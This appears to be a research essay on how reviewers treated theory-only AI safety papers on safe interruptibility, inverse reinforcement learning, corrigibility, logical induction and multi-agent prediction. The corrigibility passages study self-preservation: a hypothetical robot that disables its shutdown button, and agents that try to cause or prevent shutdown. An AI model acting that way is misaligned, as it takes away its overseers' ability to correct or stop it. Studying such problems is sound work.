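A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and keeps a separate value for each combination of actions. Interruptions change how often each combination occurs but not what follows it, so the updates don't depend on θ. The proof needs only a "neutral" learning rule, one that doesn't use θ directly or through the data it learns from. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't. An independent learner observes only its own action and treats everything else as part of the environment, so its estimated value for 0 falls even though the rules of the game haven't changed. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a version of this game to prove that a neutral rule doesn't keep independent learners' updates from depending on θ.

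Their fix is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted and to discard those rounds. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories can bias learning. For example, if engineers deleted every step that ended in a fall, a robot would learn to act as if it couldn't fall. In this model, though, interruptions depend on the state before anyone acts, not on the outcome, so the remaining rounds are still representative. There may be few of them, since with ten agents, each interrupted independently a fifth of the time, only 11% of rounds would be left.

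The guarantee covers only single updates, so interruptions can still make agents visit some situations more often than others and make one stable outcome more likely when several are possible. The definition also doesn't require agents to learn anything useful, so an agent that never changed its Q-values would satisfy it.

One of the two exploration schedules in the preprint is wrong. For m agents, it makes the chance of exploring and the chance of ignoring an interruption both proportional to 1 over the mth root of n. Under constant interruption, the agents can try an arbitrary combination of actions only if all m of them explore and ignore the interruption at the same time. The probability of this is proportional to (1/n) × (1/n) = 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agents would eventually stop trying some combinations. Using the 2mth root would fix this. The other schedule,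 which uses logarithms, works without changes.

### Three reviews of the interruption paper

None of the three reviewers on NIPS's page for *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* (2017) pointed out the error in the first schedule. The first reviewer objected to a step in the appendix's proof about discarded rounds, saying that a probability lacked a necessary condition. The step is valid in the preprint, because it only uses the rule that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), so either the submitted version was different or the reviewer misread it. The same reviewer asked whether the new definition implies the old one or the reverse. The new definition doesn't imply the old one, because the agent that never updates meets only the new one. The reviewer also pointed out that cars of different brands might not tell each other about interruptions.

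The second reviewer called the paper an interesting theoretical extension but thought its setting very limited. It covers only tabular learning, in which an agent stores a separate number for each state and action, and most applications need neural networks or other approximations. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed their schedules for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, which makes learning very slow. The reviewer said it "would be nice" to have some synthetic experiments to see how much better agents could do in practice, which the theorems don't establish.

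The third reviewer admitted to not being an expert but wanted the paper published and expected other researchers to reuse its proof techniques. The reviewer mainly asked for more theory, specifically general guidelines for proving that other algorithms are safely interruptible.

### How many corrections a person has to make

In repeated inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an agent acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person's reward has a known, task-specific part and a hidden part that never changes. When a car parks, for instance, the known part rewards it for getting into the space, and the hidden part includes not boxing in the neighbours. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's expected value is more than ε below the best possible, that counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what to do.

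Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because Amin and colleagues assume that the person behaves optimally. The narrower problem is that many rewards can explain optimal behaviour in a single task. Different tasks can rule out most of these rewards. Those that remain differ only by a constant added to every state's reward, which never affects behaviour.

The agent learns fastest if it can choose the tasks. For example, if each state's hidden reward is between −1 and 1, the agent can design a task in which the person either stays in a state forever or moves to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays, the hidden reward is at least 0, so the agent adds a task reward of −0.5 and asks again. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards. One demonstration can cover every state, so seven are enough to find all the hidden rewards to within 0.01, however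 many states there are.

If the agent can't choose the tasks, it may never find the whole reward. Someone could give it the same task for ever. But in that case it could copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, so Amin and colleagues count mistakes instead. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every hidden reward still possible, and acts as if the reward at its centre were correct. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. The algorithm then draws the smallest new ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown reward values, the total number of mistakes is at most

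2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

They also prove that any algorithm must make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × log(1/ε) in the worst case. In the proof, an adversary asks about one unknown value at a time and sets each task reward so that the agent has about an even chance of being wrong.

The two bounds are far apart. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm makes at most 1,065 mistakes, while the lower bound is only about five. Both bounds count corrections rather than harm, so a mistake that barely exceeds ε counts the same as a disastrous one. They also depend on the person noticing every mistake.

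Amin and colleagues then replace full policies with single runs of behaviour, which are more realistic but noisier. The person demonstrates from the state where the agent went wrong, because they might never reach that state if they started the task again. The algorithm waits for a batch of mistakes before updating, which makes the bound larger by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

### A request for an example instead of an experiment

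NIPS's page for *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also has three reviews. The first reviewer praised the paper as a comprehensive theoretical treatment of a valuable new way to think about IRL, but found the examples in the introduction too broad and a little too "strong AI". The reviewer asked for a concrete example that readers could follow through the different algorithms, adding, "I am not asking for actual experiments here". The preprint contains the parking example, which the authors may have added in response.

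The second reviewer also wanted a concrete example, along with more intuition, and found the results sound as far as they could judge. This reviewer said it was hard to tell at such an early theoretical stage whether the approach would be tractable in interesting cases, but didn't ask for a test. The third called the problem and theorems novel and interesting, and said in one closing sentence that some empirical results would improve the paper.

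An earlier version, the unpublished preprint *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), included experiments that tested an algorithm for choosing environments on a problem inspired by behavioural psychology. The 2017 NIPS paper, which extends the preprint, was accepted without any experiments. It concentrates on repeated tasks and mistake bounds.

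### Teaching a robot in a shared game

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the robot watches a person who acts as if it weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that such a person teaches poorly, since someone making coffee efficiently won't show the robot where the spare coffee is. In cooperative IRL (CIRL), both players act and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

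In the paper's example, a human first makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot sees what she made, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth p to the human and a staple 1 − p. If p = 0.49, a human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 immediately, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. The example illustrates the paper's third theorem, which states that an expert demonstration is not always the best one.

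The first theorem reduces the two-player problem of finding the best pair of policies to a partially observable MDP (POMDP) with one decision-maker. In a POMDP, an agent can't see the full state and has to act on its beliefs about it. Here the decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players can see but doesn't know the human's reward. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible reward. The human's action then reveals something about the reward. The number of hidden states is only the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. It also follows that the robot needs to remember only its current belief about the reward, not the whole history.

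The POMDP can still be very hard to solve because there are so many rules. With three human actions and ten possible rewards, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the human has full information. They also relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

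The 2016 experiment takes place on a grid where some areas are worth more than others. A simulated human steers for the first half while the robot watches and infers the rewards. The robot then acts alone from a random starting position. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared it with an instructive demonstration, which gives up some reward to show the robot more of the map. They tested both on 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either three or ten features, and the instructive one did better on all three measures. The instructive demonstration worked best when the robot expected the human to be good but not perfect.

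This counts as an experiment because the result could have been different. The theorem shows only that expert demonstrations are suboptimal in some games, and the rule for generating instructive ones is an approximation that might have failed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest that experienced users will choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, but their simulation can't test this because no people took part.

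### What reviewers made of the grid experiment

The four reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) on NIPS's page are less favourable than those of the two papers without experiments. The first reviewer thought the work novel but found the experiment insufficient, partly because it used no real data, and said a real experimental result was important. The second liked the framework but called the theoretical results quite straightforward and some of the proofs "hand wavy", and also asked whether the experimental result might be due to the human giving only one demonstration. The third found the theory not particularly deep and thought the paper's value depended on how realistic the model was. This reviewer said the improvement in the experiment seemed significant, but couldn't tell what the human and robot were doing in it.

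The fourth reviewer doubted the novelty and technical quality, and thought the proofs of the first and third theorems were wrong or unclear. The office-supplies calculation confirms the third theorem, even if the submitted proof is flawed. On the first theorem, the reviewer objected that the robot can't simulate a coordinator whose instructions include a rule for the human. It can, because the coordinator uses only information that both players have, so each player can work out all the instructions and follow its own part.

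All four reviewers gave their confidence as 2 on a scale from 1 to 3, which meant that they had read and understood everything reasonably well (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017, *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*). None claimed to be an expert, including the one who rejected the proofs. NIPS accepted 568 of 2,425 submissions in 2016. Shah and colleagues also found that scores changed little after rebuttals, so the reply to these reviewers probably didn't change their minds. The published page has no scores for quality or novelty and no explanation of why the area chairs accepted the paper.

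One reviewer of each of the three papers asked for experiments or better ones. The paper with the grid experiment still got this request, but its reviewer wanted real results rather than just some results. The experiment may have helped anyway, since two of the paper's other reviewers mentioned the results favourably, and without them the paper would have depended on theorems that three reviewers thought weak. We can't tell from ten reviews of three accepted papers how much the experiment mattered to the decision.

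Reviewers commented on examples more often than they asked for experiments. Two praised the self-driving cars in the interruption paper, two wanted something more concrete in the repeated IRL paper, and one wanted the CIRL paper to begin with a motivating case. An example takes much less work than an experiment and serves a different purpose, which is to let readers judge whether the formal problem resembles a real one. For the second reviewer of the interruption paper, the cars made the problem clear but couldn't show how quickly the agents would learn.

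## Safety theory that was rejected or appeared at workshops and specialist venues

We did not find a rejected theory-only safety paper at ICLR or NeurIPS whose scores and reviews we could report. Such reviews would show which objections keep these papers out of the main conferences.

Theory that appeared at workshops, at specialist conferences and in journals is the next best comparison. Three well-known examples are about agents that accept being shut down, reasoning about unproved mathematics, and agents that must predict each other. A selective conference accepted the third, even though it relies on a mathematical object that no program can compute exactly.

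### Corrigibility at an AAAI workshop

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also pass this behaviour on to any systems it builds. They analysed several utility functions and could not show that any met all the requirements.

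One approach compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down. Suppose a robot values its work at 10 and shutdown at 0, and its owner will press the shutdown button with probability ½. Disabling the button lowers the robot's utility by 1. The robot disables it, because that gives it 9, while doing nothing gives it an expected 5. If the robot gets a bonus of 10 for shutting down on command, doing nothing gives it 10 whether or not the owner presses the button, and disabling the button would reduce that to 9.

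But the robot also has no reason to keep the button working, so it would leave a loose wire alone if fixing it had any downside. With a bonus of 12, the robot would press the button itself.

The paper applies ordinary expected utility to a model with one button, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Despite this tractable setting and familiar formalism, it appeared at a workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four authors worked, announced in *New paper* (2014) that the AI and Ethics workshop at AAAI 2015 had accepted it. It is unclear whether they also submitted it to a main conference. A workshop suited it in any case, because it poses a problem, which its abstract calls "wide-open", without solving it.

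Later theorems about the same problem also appeared outside the main machine learning conferences. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways. He probably chose to publish in a philosophy journal for its readers, since his subtitle calls the problem a puzzle "for decision theorists". Nayebi's proposed solution, which uses five weighted goals, appeared at an AAAI workshop in 2026.

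### Logical induction at TARK 2017

Standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe a reasoner that can be unsure about logical claims and improves its probabilities as it has more time to think. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only limited losses.

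Suppose the reasoner prices a share in "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit after another, and each share pays $1 if the claim is true. A trader who sells one share in each claim pays out about a tenth of the time and makes an average of 40 cents a share. The trader could keep profiting this way forever, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually approach 10 cents, assuming no fast method predicts the digits.

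The same idea enforces consistency between claims. If a reasoner is certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, a trader can sell a share in each for $2 total and pay out at most $1. The reasoner can't keep making this kind of mistake forever, even about programs that take too long to run.

The main result is an algorithm that meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that many other desirable properties follow from the criterion, including that the reasoner learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. The algorithm is computable but inefficient, and most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. They call it a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of the problem. The criterion isn't a usable test either, because it concerns profits over unlimited time, and nobody could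 confirm that a reasoner meets it by watching its prices for a finite number of days.

The conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK) published a 15-page version of the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2017, titled *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. TARK brings together logicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists. The new title refers to a problem this audience already recognised, because philosophers and statisticians had been writing about it since at least 1950. MIRI's page for the full paper still describes it as a preprint.

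NIPS accepted the theory-only papers on safe interruptibility and repeated inverse reinforcement learning in the same year. Both used standard reinforcement learning models and had examples involving cars. There is no sign that Garrabrant and colleagues submitted logical induction to NIPS, so these acceptances don't show that reviewers wanted familiar mathematics and would have rejected it. Logical induction is also not clearly a safety paper, because its main subject is good reasoning, not how AI systems might cause harm. It is indirectly linked to safety because, for example, an AI system that modifies itself would need some reason to trust what its later versions conclude.

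### Agents that have to predict each other

If Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulations never end. Such predictions matter in repeated games. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that the agents in a repeated game will approach an equilibrium if each starts with beliefs that contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some positive probability to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a large set of policies for the agents to consider that also includes the best policies for agents with those beliefs.

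In small examples, a player's best policy can be one of the policies the players consider. For instance, two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may consider only policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Each player then does best by cooperating until the other player seems likely enough to defect, and then defecting, which is itself one of these policies. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best policy is no longer in the set.

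*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set of policies that contains every computable policy as well as the best policies for agents who believe the other agents' policies come from that set. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may also consult the oracle.

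When a program's true probability of outputting 1 equals p, the rules allow a reflective oracle to give either answer or to answer at random. This lets the oracle handle a program that asks whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, and then outputs the less likely one. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, and the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½.

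An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 0.5. The oracle answers yes, so the agent takes the first action. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer either way, but then it doesn't matter which action the agent takes. The best policy therefore needs only an ordinary program and the oracle, so it is in the set that the other agents consider.

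No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. The program assigns provisional answers to the first k questions, each a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, and tests them by running the programs in those questions for k steps. It then adds another question and refines the answers, going back whenever it can't find a consistent extension. It has only finitely many options at each stage, so its answer to any given question eventually stops changing.

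This is enough for an existence proof but not for practical use, because there are about 10³⁰ ways to assign answers to the first ten questions alone. The preprint gives the search two starting points, although its own definition allows three (0, ½ and 1). This small error doesn't affect the proof, which needs only a finite number of starting points.

The results change if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they don't. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first player wins two-thirds of the time but could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first. Neither will deviate if each believes that doing so would very probably lose it all future reward. Their beliefs contain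 a grain of truth, meaning that they give the truth some probability, but the players don't discover it because they never deviate.

Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a time as if it were true. The agent therefore tries things a cautious Bayesian would avoid. They prove that agents using this method come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium in any computable environment.

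### Why UAI is the hard case

The paper by Leike and colleagues appeared at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). It does not clearly have any of the three traits. Its environments can be any computable process with any number of agents, and it relies on reflective oracles, which were only about a year old and cannot be computed. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical". Armstrong and Mindermann also used an uncomputable measure, but only to compare explanations of behaviour, whereas the agents in this paper would need the uncomputable oracle to choose their actions.

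The proofs would also have been hard to check. The published paper includes the proofs for the oracle and the set of policies but leaves those for the multi-agent results, including the convergence theorem, to Leike's doctoral thesis. Nine years later, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, devoted much of its length to expanding the earlier definitions and algorithms. Leike and Taylor are co-authors, so they presumably thought the conference paper had left readers too much to fill in.

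The question was already famous, which may be one reason the paper was accepted. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes the result as resolving a longstanding open problem in game theory. Economists had published several impossibility results about the problem, and Marcus Hutter, a well-known theorist of general reinforcement learning, had listed it as an open question in 2009. A reviewer could see that an answer was valuable without deciding whether the model resembled any real system. Soares and colleagues, by contrast, introduced their problem and their analysis together.

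The mathematics was also more familiar at UAI than it would have been elsewhere. In 2015 UAI published a paper by Leike and Hutter on the computability of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. In 2016 it also accepted a paper by Leike and others on Thompson sampling in very general environments, which the convergence result for Thompson sampling agents relies on. Some UAI reviewers evidently understood and liked this kind of work. For other readers, Leike and colleagues included a small dictionary that translates reinforcement learning terms into game theory, such as "agent" into "player" and "reward" into "payoff".

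Reflective oracles had already appeared at two specialist conferences in 2015, one on artificial general intelligence and the other on logic and rationality. Whether a formalism is familiar therefore depends on the conference and on what its reviewers have read recently. The UAI paper is still evidence that acceptance doesn't require small models or computable methods. But it presents its result as an answer to a question in game theory and doesn't discuss AI safety, so it can't show how reviewers would treat a safety claim that depended on the same mathematics.

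### Accepted theory from 2024

By comparison, the more recent *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, appeared at ICML. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a judge who couldn't answer it alone can decide which is right. An earlier version of the theory assumed that the honest side could do an exponential amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues design protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. Their abstract reports only theoretical results.

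| Work | Small model | Familiar mathematics | Computable | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | AAAI workshop |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | No | Partly, to logicians | Yes, but impractical | TARK |
| Leike and colleagues | No | Partly, to UAI reviewers | Only in the limit | UAI |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | No | To complexity theorists | Yes, efficiently | ICML |

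The paper with the smallest model and simplest mathematics appeared at a workshop, the opposite of what one would expect if those traits were enough for acceptance. But the papers also differ in how much they prove. Soares and colleagues left their problem unsolved, while each of the others has a positive result. Four papers are too few to separate these influences, especially when we don't know which of them a main conference considered.

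*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), by Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, has no listed venue, though one can infer little from that. They use Markov decision processes (MDPs) to study whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment will also not resist it in a similar one. They prove that this holds in some cases and fails in others. For example, shutting down can be optimal for an agent that gets no reward whether it is on or off, but a tiny reward for staying on would make it optimal never to shut down.

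The preprint's subject and formalism are close to those of the power-seeking paper that NeurIPS accepted as a spotlight in 2021. The preprint's public record lists no conference or journal. NeurIPS may have rejected it, or its authors may never have submitted it anywhere.

### A rejection for too little theory

One first-hand account concerns *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, which was not theory-only and appeared in 2019 at HRI, a conference on human–robot interaction. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose payoffs the chooser doesn't know at first. The paper changes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning so that the human doesn't know their own reward and has to learn it by trying things, as people do with unfamiliar food.

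According to the paper's first author, ICML rejected an earlier version in 2018. That version proposed a very general framework and tested it by training neural networks to assist simulated humans. The reviewers objected that most of the experiments covered only bandits. They also asked what readers should conclude from the framework and whether any theorems supported those conclusions. Many of them mistakenly thought that the neural network represented the human.

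The researchers then limited the paper to bandits, which made results much easier to prove, and added some of the theory. They missed the ICLR deadline and submitted to HRI, partly because two of them liked the conference. The paper received decent reviews and was accepted. The first author now has mixed feelings about the narrower scope, because it removed much of what had made the original framework interesting.

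This is one author's recollection, about seven years later, of reviews that aren't public. The first version was also rushed, with much of the text finished in the last few days before the deadline. Still, the ICML reviewers had experiments and asked for theorems, which is some evidence against the idea that they mainly want experiments. The account also somewhat supports the tractable-setting explanation, since a smaller model made the proofs possible, although the change of conference may have mattered just as much.

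Koen Holtman, who has also worked on corrigibility, says he can't entirely blame people for neglecting his first paper on the subject, because it is full of dense mathematics. He presented the same results with more accessible mathematics in two later papers, but people somewhat neglected those too. His comments are about readers, not conference reviewers, but they suggest that simpler mathematics isn't always enough to attract attention.

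We found no author who said they had decided not to submit a theory-only safety paper because it lacked experiments, or had added experiments only to satisfy reviewers. We could easily have missed such cases, because authors who never submit a paper have no reviews to write about, and authors rarely explain why they included an experiment.

### Rejected, never submitted or sent elsewhere

A publication record may not show why a theory paper appeared where it did. A workshop paper may be one that NeurIPS rejected, one that its authors thought was unfinished, or one that they wrote for that workshop. The bandit paper's record lists only HRI, not the ICML rejection or the missed ICLR deadline.

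Estimates of how conferences treat theory depend heavily on whether papers that appeared elsewhere were rejected from main conferences or never submitted to them. Suppose researchers write 100 theory-only safety papers, of which ten appear at main conferences and 90 elsewhere. If they submitted all 100 to main conferences, the acceptance rate was 10%, well below the usual rate of about 25%. If they submitted only 20, it was 50%. The published papers and their venues would be the same in both cases.

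The norm of requiring experiments could therefore be strong even if conferences rarely reject theory papers. Authors who expect reviewers to demand experiments may send their work to a workshop or a philosophy journal, or leave it as a preprint. Those who still submit to a main conference would then tend to have unusually strong theorems, so their acceptance rate could be high. The same pattern would appear if authors simply preferred other readers, as Thornley may have done, and only the authors can say which reason applied.

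### What the missing rejections would tell us

Without rejected papers, we can't compare scores or find out whether missing experiments, unrealistic assumptions, unclear relevance or errors most often prevent acceptance.

Three of the ten reviews of the papers on interruption and correction asked for missing experiments. As a rough starting point, suppose that this 30% is typical for accepted theory papers and that the figure for rejected ones is 60%, which is an invented number because we have no data on the real one. For a paper with a 25% chance of acceptance, one review that asked for experiments would then lower the chance to 14%, and one that didn't would raise it to 37%.

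Anyone with the time could collect some rejected submissions from ICLR. They would have to read each one to decide whether it is theory-only, because titles and abstracts often omit small experiments. They would also have to look for later versions under other titles. Garrabrant and colleagues changed their title for TARK, and the bandit paper got a new title after ICML, so a search for the published title could miss the rejected submission.

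Meta-reviews should be more useful than a count of objections for finding out why papers were rejected, since area chairs often explain which objections were decisive. A reviewer who finds a theorem trivial may also object that the paper has no experiments, even though they would have rejected it with experiments too.
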